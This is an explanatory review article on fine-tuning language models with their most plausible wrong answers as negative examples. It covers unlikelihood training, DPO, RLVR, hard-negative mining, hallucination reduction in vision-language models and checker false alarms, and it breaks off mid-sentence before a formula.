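# Training Language Models on Their Most Plausible Errors

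## What are a model's most plausible errors, and how can it be trained against them?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. It answers a question with either the most likely continuation or a random one drawn according to those probabilities. Developers first train the model to predict a vast body of existing text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples to shape how it answers. Most of these examples are good answers, which the training makes more likely. Others are *negative examples*, outputs that the training makes less likely. Any text can serve as a negative example, even gibberish, but one line of research uses the wrong answers to which the model assigns the highest probabilities, such as a superstition it repeats or a sum it consistently gets wrong in the same way.

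### One question, four answers

In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) trained models on school science questions, such as which of sodium, chlorine, table salt and salt water is a compound. The answer is table salt, because sodium and chlorine are elements and salt water is a mixture.

A model first gives each candidate a raw score, its *logit*. The *softmax* then turns the scores into probabilities, by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the sum of the results:

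$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of answer *i*. With invented logits for a model that has the wrong favourite, the sum looks like this:

| Answer | Logit | *e* to the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| salt water | 3 | 20.1 | 70% |
| table salt | 2 | 7.4 | 26% |
| chlorine | 0 | 1.0 | 3% |
| sodium | −1 | 0.4 | 1% |

The share of the total that falls on an answer, or on a group of answers, is its *probability mass*. A real model applies the softmax to tokens (words or pieces of words), choosing among tens of thousands of candidates at every step. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long answers come out less likely than short ones regardless of whether they are true. The testing software Hamdan and Yuret used adjusts for this by comparing likelihood per character.

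Fine-tuning usually pairs the question with the right answer and minimises −log *p*(table salt). Each training step then raises the logit of table salt in proportion to 1 − 0.26 = 0.74 and lowers every other answer's logit in proportion to that answer's probability: 0.70 for salt water, 0.03 for chlorine and 0.01 for sodium. Salt water's logit falls the most, but only because salt water is likely and isn't the recorded answer. Nothing in the training example marks it as false. If the options had included "sodium chloride", the chemical name of table salt, the same step would have lowered its logit too.

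The problem is worse in a full network, because answers share parameters and making one more likely tends to do the same for similar answers. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) fine-tuned models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preferred responses and tracked the probability of other possible responses to 500 of the same prompts. Responses similar to the trained one, including unsuitable ones, became more likely early in training and less likely only later. Ungrammatical strings became less likely from the start. Hamdan and Yuret found a related effect on the science questions. Fine-tuning Mistral-7B on 6,615 right answers raised its accuracy from 60% to 66% and made the right answers more likely, but the most likely wrong answers hardly became less likely. Ren describes ordinary fine-tuning as covering "what to do" and methods with negative examples as adding "what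 not to do".

### Plausible to whom?

A *plausible error* is a wrong output to which the model in training gives high probability. In the table, "salt water" is a plausible error and "sodium" is not. No fixed threshold separates plausible errors from other errors, and an error that is plausible for one model may be improbable for another, or for the same model a thousand training steps later. A *self-generated error* is a wrong output that a developer obtains by sampling from the model in training. Most self-generated errors are plausible because sampling produces likely outputs more often, but it can also produce an unlikely one.

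The literature uses "plausible" more loosely. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, call a wrong solution plausible when it looks good to a judge. Their judge is partly a reward model, a second network that scores the quality of a mathematical solution. In their lead example, it gives a plausible wrong solution +3.34, the correct solution +3.21, and an ordinary wrong attempt at the same problem −3.13. A separate model, which they trained to be wrong in a convincing way, writes the plausible wrong solutions. The scoring does not account for how likely the model in training would be to write them itself.

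A third notion is the *near miss*, a wrong output that differs little from a right one in content or wording, whatever its probability. Hamdan and Yuret use "near miss" and "plausible" more or less interchangeably, and in practice they pick one of the same question's wrong options at random, so sodium and salt water both count.

Multiplication shows how much the three can differ. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) reports that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, answered 14812 when asked for 1241 × 123. The correct product is 152,643.

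- 14,812 is what GPT-3 actually produced, so it is the candidate for a plausible error. It would convince few people, because 1241 × 100 is already 124,100.
- 152,644 is a near miss, one digit off. It need not be likely under any model, and it isn't convincing either, since two odd numbers cannot have an even product.
- 163,812 is the result of a tidy calculation that miscopies 123 as 132 and makes no further mistake. A reader who checks the steps but not the first line may well accept it. It shares only its first digit with the right answer, and there is no reason to think GPT-3 favoured it.

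The three often coincide, which is presumably why authors switch between them. But a result about convincing errors does not necessarily apply to likely ones.

The near miss is the oldest of the three ideas. Hamdan and Yuret trace it to Winston's 1970 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*. The standard illustration, which Winston works through for students in *Lecture 15*, is a program that learns what an arch is from toy blocks. The teacher shows an arch, then the same blocks with the top no longer resting on the uprights, and labels the second arrangement "not an arch". The method depends on the teacher changing one thing at a time. Here only the support relation differs, so the program can conclude at once that the top of an arch must rest on the uprights. A second near miss, with the uprights pushed together, teaches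 it that they must not touch. Positive examples loosen the program's description (the top may be red as well as white), and near misses tighten it.

Later work in computer vision drew training examples from the learner's own mistakes instead of having a teacher choose them. In hard negative mining, for which Hamdan and Yuret cite Felzenszwalb and colleagues (2008), engineers run a partly trained detector over pictures that do not contain the object, collect the patches it scores highly, and train on those patches as negatives. A negative is "hard" because the detector scores it highly, even if it looks little like the object to a person. Hard negatives are therefore a closer precedent than Winston's blocks for plausible errors in language models.

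### Four kinds of plausible error

*Common misconceptions.* Some errors are likely because they are common in the training text. Lin and colleagues call a false answer an *imitative falsehood* if it has high likelihood on the model's training text, and they wrote 817 questions in 38 categories to provoke such answers. They first drafted questions that some people would get wrong and discarded those that GPT-3 consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them first. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models generally did worse. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered only that you smash a mirror.

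Those scores are from 2021 and are weak evidence about current models, but the reasoning behind them is less dated. GPT-3 got its multiplication wrong because it had learned too little from its training text, which more scale should fix. It got the mirror question wrong because it had learned that text well, so more scale alone should make this kind of error worse. Lin and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning with an objective other than imitation was the more promising remedy. They also conceded that a model might get some of their questions wrong because of odd phrasing rather than a misconception.

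A model may give a popular answer to an obscure question. With little information about a minor Austrian composer, it may give Vienna as the birthplace because Vienna so often follows "Austrian composer born in". Ren, drawing on a classification of hallucinations by Ravichander and colleagues, describes a similar case in programming. Asked for code that computes an F1 score, a common accuracy measure, with the scikit-learn library, the model imports a function named `fscore`. The library has no such function, but people use the word loosely in forum posts, and the model produces the familiar name instead of the real one. Ren hypothesizes that fine-tuning on one question also raises the probability of its answer under similar questions. In the experiments, answers to other training questions gained probability throughout, but more slowly than the right answer.

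A biography may be correct except for a year of death. Such a small slip is a near miss, and it is also a plausible error if the model gives the wrong year a higher probability than the right one. Small slips are hard to train against because the error is in only a few tokens, while common training methods score the response as a whole, so a penalty for the wrong year also falls on the true sentences.

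In a confident reasoning error, the model repeatedly goes wrong on the way to the answer. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy problem in which Alice has three apples, buys two and gives one away. A model that adds the last apple instead of subtracting it gets six, and if it does so in most of its attempts, six is a plausible error. In longer problems, each step can look reasonable while the chain as a whole fails, which makes the faulty step hard to find even when the final answer is plainly wrong.

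### Three ways to train against an error

The most direct method is *unlikelihood training*. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, devised it against repetition: when their model always chose the likeliest next word, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. For a set *C* of unwanted tokens, the loss is

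$$L_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_{c \in C} \log\bigl(1 - p(c \mid \text{context})\bigr)$$

Welleck and colleagues filled *C* with words that had already occurred, and added the ordinary loss on the correct next word. In a second version, they let the model write a continuation and penalised the repeats in it, an early use of self-generated errors. *C* can also hold a false answer, since the formula isn't specific to repetition. The loss is 1.20 if *C* holds "salt water", which the model gives a probability of 70%, and about 0.01 if it holds "sodium", at 1%. The penalty therefore falls mostly on plausible errors.

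*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) works on pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take a prompt *x* with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, and compare the model in training, π, with a frozen copy of where it started, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\bigr), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

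Here $\Delta(y)$ is the change in a response's log-probability since training began, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between zero and one, and β sets how strongly the new model is kept close to the reference model. The loss falls as the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities grows beyond what it was in the reference model. The less that gap has grown for a pair, the more weight the pair gets. When training starts, π and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are identical, so both changes are zero and every pair has the same loss, log 2, whether the rejected answer is salt water or sodium. DPO has no built-in preference for plausible errors, so whoever assembles the pairs has to include them.

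In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) the model supplies them itself. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe for open language models, which swapped the usual learned reward model for a program that checks the answer. In the form that Zhu and colleagues analyse, the model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt *y* earns a reward *r* of +1 if the checker accepts it and −1 if not:

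$$L_{\text{RLVR}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\bigl[r(x, y)\bigr]$$

For a single question, this is the probability of being wrong minus the probability of being right, which for the salt question is 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48. Zhu and colleagues draw eight attempts per problem. Salt water, at 70%, is almost certain to appear among them, while sodium would appear in fewer than one set of eight in ten. Sampling alone therefore directs most of the penalty at the most likely errors. However, RLVR needs an automatic checker, which exists for arithmetic but not for superstitions about mirrors. A crude checker that accepts only the string "table salt" and rejects "sodium chloride" also creates a *mislabelled negative*, a right answer that the model then learns to avoid.

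The attempts in RLVR are *on-policy*, meaning that they come from the current model ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for a model that chooses actions). Examples are *off-policy* when they come from elsewhere or from an earlier version of the same model. Most developers run DPO off-policy, with pairs collected in advance, although on-policy variants exist. The convincing errors used by Di and colleagues are also off-policy, since one specially trained model writes them for every model that learns from them. The difference matters because training lowers the probability of the mistakes it targets, so a list of a model's most likely mistakes becomes less accurate as training continues. By the end, the list may consist of answers the model would hardly ever give.

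### What a lower probability can change

Suppose training cuts salt water from 70% to 10%. Whether that is an improvement depends on the measure, and there are at least four.

*Accuracy* is the share of questions a model gets right. It rises if table salt becomes the model's most probable answer. *Calibration* is how closely the model's confidence matches its accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. A model can become more accurate but worse calibrated if it grows more confident in all its answers, including those it still gets wrong.

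*Abstention* is declining to answer, or admitting ignorance. Some tests can count it as accuracy. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to all 817 questions would score 100%. To guard against this, they also record whether answers are informative. When answers must be both truthful and informative, the human participant's score drops from 94% to 87%, and the best model's from 58% to 21%.

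A model is *honest* to the extent that its assertions match what it internally represents as true. A model that has learned only the superstition about mirrors is wrong but not dishonest when it repeats it, while a model that represents the facts and still asserts the superstition is both. Lin and colleagues doubted in 2021 that anyone could systematically tell these cases apart. Training also shouldn't remove all knowledge of a falsehood. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a model should be aware of a misconception that half the population believes, without asserting it half the time.

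Hard negative mining in vision could leave these matters aside, because a detector that stops mistaking a lamp-post for a pedestrian can report nothing. A language model's probabilities have to sum to one, so the 60 points taken from "salt water" must go to "table salt", to "I don't know", or, if the model's second choice was "chlorine", quite possibly to "chlorine". The central question about training on plausible errors is where that probability goes, because this determines whether suppressing a tempting error improves the model or only puts another error in its place.

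## How are tempting errors found and made into training examples?

To suppress a plausible error, a developer first needs to find an answer that is both wrong and likely. It is hard to meet both conditions because a capable model's most likely answers are mostly right. Existing methods differ mainly in whether they ensure that the answer is wrong or that it is likely.

### Sampling the model's own answers

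The simplest method is to ask the model the same question several times and keep the answers that a checker rejects. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open reasoning model, attempt about 250,000 mathematics problems four times each. A standard checking program compared the final answers with the recorded ones and rejected 226,000 responses.

Most errors that a model generates itself in this way are ones it is likely to make, but four attempts are too few to show how likely each one is. A wrong answer that appears three times is almost certainly a plausible error, while one that appears once could have a probability of 40% or 2%. Some developers therefore use a procedure called beam search to look for the most likely answers directly. The checker is the weak point in both methods, because more than a third of the 226,000 rejected responses were correct.

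### Editing right answers and borrowing wrong ones

A developer can also start from a right answer and change a name, a number or a date. Sheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized Contrastive Decoding with Hard Negative Samples for LLM Hallucination Mitigation*, give the example of the 2004 Boxing Day tsunami, which a model might place in 2003 or 2005. If the original answer was right, the edited one can be labeled false with little risk of a mistake. But even though the edited answer is close to the right one, the model may give it a low probability, which the developer can check by running the edited sentence through the model.

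In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) make this objection to POVID and HALVA, two methods for vision-language models, which take an image along with text. Both methods insert false details into correct descriptions of pictures. Yang, Luo and colleagues argue that because the model didn't make these errors itself, training on them does little to reduce the errors it does make.

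A comparison in Nam and Jeong (2026), *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, only partly fits the argument. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, mentioned objects that weren't in the picture in 51% of its descriptions. HALVA reduced this to 41% and POVID to 32%, while RLAIF-V, which samples both responses in each pair from the model, reduced it to 9%. However, TPR, which also rewrites parts of responses, reduced it to 11%. The methods also differ in their data and training, not only in where the errors come from.

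Multiple-choice tests offer ready-made wrong answers, or *distractors*. In the science question from Hamdan and Yuret, these were sodium, chlorine and salt water. The examiner has marked them as wrong, so few will be mislabelled. But examiners write distractors to tempt pupils, and a model may give them very little probability. With the invented probabilities used earlier, salt water is the plausible error, and a random choice among the three picks it only one time in three. Scoring each option with the model and taking the likeliest wrong one solves that problem, but it takes one pass through the model per option. It still finds only the most tempting error on the list, and a model that answers in its own words may be more likely to make an error that no examiner thought of.

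### Hiding what the model expects to see

Vision-language models make a kind of error that developers can provoke on purpose. A model that has read many descriptions of kitchens tends to mention a sink whether or not the picture shows one. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HII-DPO*, exploit this by covering up the sink:

1. An object detector finds an object in a photograph, and a program masks it. The two steps repeat until the detector no longer finds the object.
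2. The model in training describes the masked picture ten times. If at least five descriptions still mention the hidden object, the picture stays in the collection.
3. The model writes further descriptions of these pictures sentence by sentence. The detector looks for each object mentioned, and a sentence with an object it can't find becomes the rejected half of a pair. The preferred half is an accurate sentence that the model wrote after the same opening text.

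This is the only one of these methods that explicitly tests how often the current model makes the error, using the five-in-ten rule. The errors it finds are plausible for that model, though only in doctored pictures. They count as wrong only in the narrow sense that the model asserts something the visible part of the picture doesn't support. A person shown a kitchen with a covered patch might also guess that there is a sink behind it.

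DPO on these pairs cut the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions that mentioned absent objects from 53% to 4% on a standard test with ordinary photographs. On a separate set of masked pictures, the share that named the hidden object fell from 69% to 19%. When asked directly whether the object was visible, the model still answered yes 28% of the time, down from 52%, so the training evidently reduced errors in descriptions more than errors in answers to direct questions.

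When Yang, Guo and colleagues masked each object only once, the figure on the standard test was 9% instead of 4%. They attribute the difference to parts of the object that stayed visible, which made some sentences labeled false arguably true.

In another version of the image method, the negative example is an altered picture. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) describes a method that blurs, pixelates or edits the image and keeps the question and answer fixed, so that the model learns to give the answer a lower probability when the evidence is missing. However, Yang, Guo and colleagues point out that parts of the answer may still be true of the altered picture. When they added masked pictures to an existing training set as negative examples, the share of descriptions that mentioned absent objects fell from 5.5% to 1.5%, but accuracy on a general test of questions about images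 also fell, from 78.4% to 77.0%. They suggest that such training makes models less likely to give detail.

### Building pairs from the model's own descriptions

In *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) focused on checking responses and didn't alter the pictures. They trained a classifier, built on the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-7B, with 8,400 responses that another model had labelled. The classifier takes the picture, the question, the correct answer and a response, and estimates the probability that the response contains a hallucination, meaning a claim that the picture contradicts or doesn't support.

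Training ran in two rounds. In the first, the preferred response was the recorded right answer and the rejected one was a hallucinated response from the model. In the second, the updated model wrote five new responses to each prompt. The response that the classifier rated least likely to be hallucinated became the preferred one, and the response it rated most likely became the rejected one. If the classifier rated all five above 50% or all five below it, Yu and colleagues dropped the prompt. They ended up with 6,400 pairs.

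The model generates the rejected response itself, and the response is probably fairly typical of its output. But this procedure selects the response that the classifier labels a hallucination with the highest confidence, which isn't necessarily the hallucination the model is most likely to generate.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Descriptions with absent objects (300 pictures) | Hallucinated answers (96 questions) |
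|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55% | 61% |
| After the first round | 49% | 50% |
| Second round, plain DPO | 14% | 34% |
| Same, with recorded answers as the preferred responses | 24% | 48% |
| Same, without dropping one-sided prompts | 19% | 65% |
| Full method | 12% | 30% |

For the fourth row, Yu and colleagues replaced only the preferred responses and kept the same self-generated errors as negatives. The ten-point gap on the pictures therefore shows the value of preferred answers in the model's own style. This is a narrower test than the comparison of on-policy and off-policy data that they present it as.

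In the fifth row, keeping the one-sided prompts nearly doubled the data but raised hallucinated answers above their starting level. When all five responses to a prompt are sound, one still becomes a negative, and when all five are hallucinated, one becomes the example to imitate. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two kinds of prompts.

The full method weights each pair. A pair counts fully when training hasn't yet moved the model towards either response, and as little as half when the model has already learned it or has drifted strongly towards the rejected response. Yu and colleagues give less weight to pairs where the model has drifted because these may be mislabelled rather than difficult. The gain over plain DPO is about four pictures and four questions, too few to settle whether the weights help. On another test, the trained model mentioned 49% of the objects present,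 down from 52%, so some of the improvement may come from saying less.

Nam and Jeong replaced both the preferred and the rejected description in each pair. They had the model write eight descriptions of each picture, with a list of visible objects as a hint, and a larger model chose the best and the worst. The average hallucination score of LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 25.2 to 3.7. When other, mostly much larger models wrote the descriptions, it fell only to between 11.2 and 16.0. This supports using the model's own outputs, although the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the rejected descriptions. The model also wrote those descriptions under slightly different conditions from training, when it had no hint.

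### Engineered hallucinations, from easy to hard

Convincing false answers from other sources can still be useful training data, at least for a model that detects them. In *Teaching with Lies*, Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025) trained detectors that read a question, some background text and an answer, and decide whether the answer is hallucinated. They started from Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and applied DPO to 17,000 pairs from two collections of engineered false answers, MedHallu (medicine) and HaluEval (general). In each pair, the factual answer was the preferred response and the engineered answer was the rejected one.

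MiniCheck, a separate fact-checking model, scored how well the background text seemed to support each false answer. One question was whether chemotherapy before the main treatment has a role in a certain throat cancer. An ordinary failed answer, that it has none, scored 24%. An engineered answer, that it plays a critical role in preventing spread in early-stage patients, scored 43%. Pandit and colleagues discarded false answers below 25% and presented the rest from lowest score to highest, so "hard" means a high MiniCheck score. They didn't measure how much probability the Llama models gave to these answers.

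The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated with the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags. The 3-billion-parameter model's F1 rose from 0.50 to 0.76 on MedHallu and from 0.73 to 0.75 on HaluEval. With the same material in random order, it scored only 0.69 on MedHallu and 0.63 on HaluEval. Leaving out the hardest examples, false answers that scored above 75%, lowered the average F1 from 0.76 to 0.71.

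The smaller model's F1 on MedHallu rose from 0.11 to 0.66, but this result is much weaker than it looks. The model's accuracy was only 53%, and because about half of the test answers are hallucinated, a detector that flags everything would also have an F1 of about 0.66.

Pandit and colleagues also trained the 3-billion-parameter model on ordinary failed answers from a language model. It reached an F1 of 0.69 on MedHallu, compared with 0.73 when trained on engineered errors (or 0.76, which they report elsewhere for apparently the same model). The test answers were also engineered, so the engineered training set resembled them more closely, and the result doesn't necessarily contradict the image studies, where the model's own errors worked best. A detector trained on MedHallu alone scored 0.63 on HaluEval, below the untrained model's 0.73, which suggests that it learned the style of one collection.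 The detector trained on both collections gained between 2.5 and 6.4 points of accuracy on three unrelated tests.

Errors can also be too convincing, or at least come from too strong a source. In *ELECTRA*, Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained two networks on ordinary text. A *generator* replaced some words with plausible alternatives, and a *discriminator* classified each word as original or replaced. A stronger generator produces more plausible replacements, yet the discriminator learned most when the generator was a quarter to half its own size. Clark and colleagues speculated that a stronger generator makes the task too hard, and that the discriminator then uses its capacity to model the generator instead of the language. *Efficient transfer learning for NLP with ELECTRA* (2021), a reimplementation, found that training could collapse when the generator was larger than recommended.

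The way words were labeled may have contributed. When the generator happened to restore the original word, Clark and colleagues labeled it as original, which improved results moderately. They still labeled a good synonym as fake. In "the judge read the verdict", a strong generator may well replace "read" with "delivered", and the discriminator then has to treat good English as an error. Training the two networks together also gave the discriminator easy fakes first, because the generator started out weak. When the generator was trained first, the discriminator sometimes failed to learn at all.

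### When the "error" is right

A checker that wrongly rejects a fixed share of right answers does the most damage where right answers are most common. Let *f* be that share, and let *q* be the share of answers that are right. If the checker also catches every wrong answer, the mislabelled share of the rejected answers is

$$\frac{fq}{fq + (1-q)}$$

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports an average *f* of 14% for rule-based checkers on widely used mathematics datasets. The table applies this rate to 1,000 questions, using invented figures for how often each kind of answer is right.

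| Answer sent to the checker | Right | Right but rejected | Wrong and rejected | Mislabelled share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's top answer | 900 | 126 | 100 | 56% |
| A less likely answer | 500 | 70 | 500 | 12% |
| An unlikely answer | 50 | 7 | 950 | 1% |

The checker is equally good in every row. But a developer who wants only the most tempting errors will take the rejected answers from the top row, and more than half of those answers are correct.

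In *TinyV*, Xu and colleagues had two other language models re-examine 226,000 responses that the checker had rejected. Both models judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) to be right, and a manual review of 200 of those found only one that the models had misjudged. The full set, four attempts at each of 250,000 problems, had about a million responses, most of them right, so the checker had rejected only about one right answer in ten. It usually did so because of wording, formatting or notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

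In practice, false-alarm rates vary between questions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a checker that works without a recorded answer. It rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of questions, but only 0.6% of right answers to the easiest quarter. At 0.6%, the mislabelled share in the top row would be about 5%, so the calculation overstates the danger when the questions a model usually gets right are also easy to check. The danger is greatest when a model usually gets the questions right but their answers are hard to check.

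Engineers who build search systems met this problem earlier. To train a system that finds passages relevant to a question, they used highly ranked passages without a "relevant" label as hard negatives. In MS MARCO, a common dataset, people had marked an average of 1.1 relevant passages per question in a collection of 8.8 million. In *RocketQA*, Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) manually checked top-ranked passages without the label and found that 70% were relevant. These passages lacked the label because the annotators had never reviewed them.

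Qu and colleagues added a slower, more accurate model that reads the question and passage together, and kept only the passages it confidently rated as irrelevant. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022), a survey, notes that the system's performance dropped quickly when it was trained on hard negatives without this filter. Such a filter also discards real errors that are plausible enough to fool the second model.

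### Keeping the errors current

A developer's list of errors goes out of date as training makes those errors less likely, and it may lack the errors that replace them. For example, if the model now gives "salt water" a probability of 5% and "chlorine" 40%, a list made before training may have no pair with "chlorine" as the rejected answer.

Yang, Luo and colleagues define "on-policy" more loosely than usual. They count any response to which the starting model gives more than some small probability, arguing that fine-tuning barely shifts these probabilities. This is reasonable for light training but harder to accept for a run like that of Yu and colleagues, which eliminated more than three-quarters of the faulty descriptions.

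One remedy is to give each negative less weight as its probability falls, as Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) do in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*. This adds little computation because DPO already calculates these probabilities. But weighting can only reduce the influence of old errors, so Zhang and colleagues also mix in new ones from the current model.

Finding new errors requires generating new answers and checking each one. For a single round, Yu and colleagues needed five responses to each of at least 6,400 prompts, so they had at least 32,000 responses to generate and classify. RLVR collects new errors continuously, which takes many more answers. In their training runs, Xu and colleagues used 5,000 problems, with eight attempts per problem and twelve passes through the set, for a total of 480,000 attempts. Re-examining rejected answers with large language models at that scale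 was too expensive for routine use, so they trained a small model to do it.

The checker can go out of date too. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a checker without access to recorded answers caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. A developer who updates the set of errors but keeps such a checker will miss most of the new ones.

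## Do plausible errors teach a model more than obvious ones?

Finding a model's most plausible errors takes more work than collecting arbitrary wrong answers, so it is worth doing only if the model learns more from plausible errors. The most direct evidence that it does comes from Hamdan and Yuret's unusual use of negative examples.

### Two copies of one model

They made two copies of a pretrained model and fine-tuned one on right answers and the other on wrong answers. This was ordinary fine-tuning for both, so neither learned to avoid anything. The wrong answers have their effect only at test time, when each candidate answer *a* to a question *q* gets a score:

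$$\text{score}(a) = \log p_{+}(a \mid q) - \log p_{-}(a \mid q)$$

Here $p_{+}$ is the probability from the right-answer copy and $p_{-}$ is the probability from the wrong-answer copy. Suppose the right-answer copy gives salt water 50% and table salt 40%, so on its own it would pick salt water. If the wrong-answer copy gives them 70% and 10%, salt water scores log(0.5/0.7) = −0.34 and table salt scores log(0.4/0.1) = 1.39, so the pair picks table salt.

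Hamdan and Yuret tested three models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, where the model chooses the right ending for a short description.

| Accuracy | Before fine-tuning | Right answers only | Both copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ARC | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B, HellaSwag | 83.2% | 84.7% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, ARC | 63.7% | 64.1% | 80.6% |
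| Mistral-7B-Instruct, HellaSwag | 84.6% | 83.6% | 95.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ARC | 52.2% | 54.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, HellaSwag | 73.1% | 72.5% | 90.7% |

Mistral-7B's score on ARC jumped nearly 15 points when the number of wrong answers rose from 64 to 128, which took only eight more training steps. Doubling the number of right answers added less than one point on average. The right answers were hardly necessary, since accuracy followed a similar curve when the original model replaced the copy trained on them.

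To test whether plausibility mattered, Hamdan and Yuret trained the wrong-answer copy on three kinds of text. For the question about compounds, these were a wrong option from the same question ("salt water"), a wrong option from another science question ("reduce the energy requirements") and a wrong ending from HellaSwag ("is playing the piano"). Accuracy was higher when the wrong answers were more plausible, but even the HellaSwag endings gave an accuracy of about 70%, more than training on right answers alone. This may be because subtracting a second model's score cancels whatever makes an answer likely regardless of the question, such as common wording.

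The comparison shows that on-topic wrong answers teach a model more than off-topic ones. It doesn't show that the most tempting option teaches more than the others, because the on-topic answers mix salt water and sodium at random.

### Facts or the style of wrong answers?

Hamdan and Yuret argue that wrong answers to a few hundred questions can't supply the facts needed to answer other questions. They conclude that the model already knew those facts but gave too much probability to plausible alternatives. As evidence, they report that the wrong-answer copy gave less probability to the right answers to test questions and more to the most tempting wrong ones, although it had never trained on a right answer.

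The same pattern could appear if the copy learned how test writers phrase their wrong options. That shortcut would also take few examples to learn and also carry over to new questions from the same test. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested how well four models could choose the right answer from the options alone, without seeing the question. On HellaSwag, Llama 2 70B picked the right ending 58.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. People wrote the right endings in HellaSwag and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may well explain part of this result. Across ARC, HellaSwag and a third test, the models beat the baseline of always choosing the most common letter in 11 of 12 cases.

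Besides using style as a clue, a model can sometimes infer the question from the answer options. Balepur and colleagues looked at 43 ARC cases in which Llama 2 had guessed an answerable question and then picked the right option. In 42% of them, the guessed question had the same meaning as the real one.

The 96% on HellaSwag is therefore weak evidence about facts. The ARC result is stronger evidence, because wrong options borrowed from other ARC questions taught less than wrong options from the same question, even though both have much the same style. But topic confounds this comparison. A copy trained on borrowed options learns to give off-topic answers, which doesn't help when every option is on topic. Hiding the questions from both copies would be a better control, but Hamdan and Yuret report no such test.

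Their method also only ranks answers it is given. They concede that generating text with two copies is difficult and suggest using the pair to check answers or detect hallucinations. So the jump in accuracy measures how well the two copies recognise errors together, and a single model trained against its errors may behave differently.

### Does a better rejected response help?

DPO trains a single model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, tested whether the preferred or the rejected response matters more. They collected five responses to each prompt, and a reward model ranked them as best, high, medium, low and worst. They trained Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an open model without prior preference training, on different combinations of these responses. The table shows the results with 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely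 used preference dataset. In AlpacaEval 2, a judge model compares the responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and the score corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. GSM8K is a test of school mathematics.

| Preferred / rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.7 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
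| Best / medium | 34.2 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 56.1 | 79.3 |

Changing the preferred response moved the AlpacaEval score by almost 11 points, while changing the rejected response moved it by 3. If anything, training with rejected responses that were nearly as good as the preferred ones gave slightly worse results than training with plainly bad ones. On a smaller dataset, the quality of the rejected responses made no consistent difference.

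In a further experiment, Pan and colleagues kept the preferred responses fixed and chose worse rejected responses, which widened the quality gap between the two. The AlpacaEval score rose by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. When they improved the preferred responses and kept the gap roughly constant, the score rose by 7.1 to 8.7 points.

They also tried rejected responses that the current model generated during training. This scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval, close to the 35.8 from plain fine-tuning on the preferred responses. However, nobody had checked that these rejected responses were errors. A small share of self-generated rejected responses helped more in another experiment. When they made up 10% of the data, AlpacaEval rose from 34.5 to 39.4 and GSM8K from 80.8 to 82.2, but TruthfulQA fell from 58.6 to 56.7.

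Their theory explains why the quality of a rejected response might matter so little. If preferred and rejected responses come independently from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

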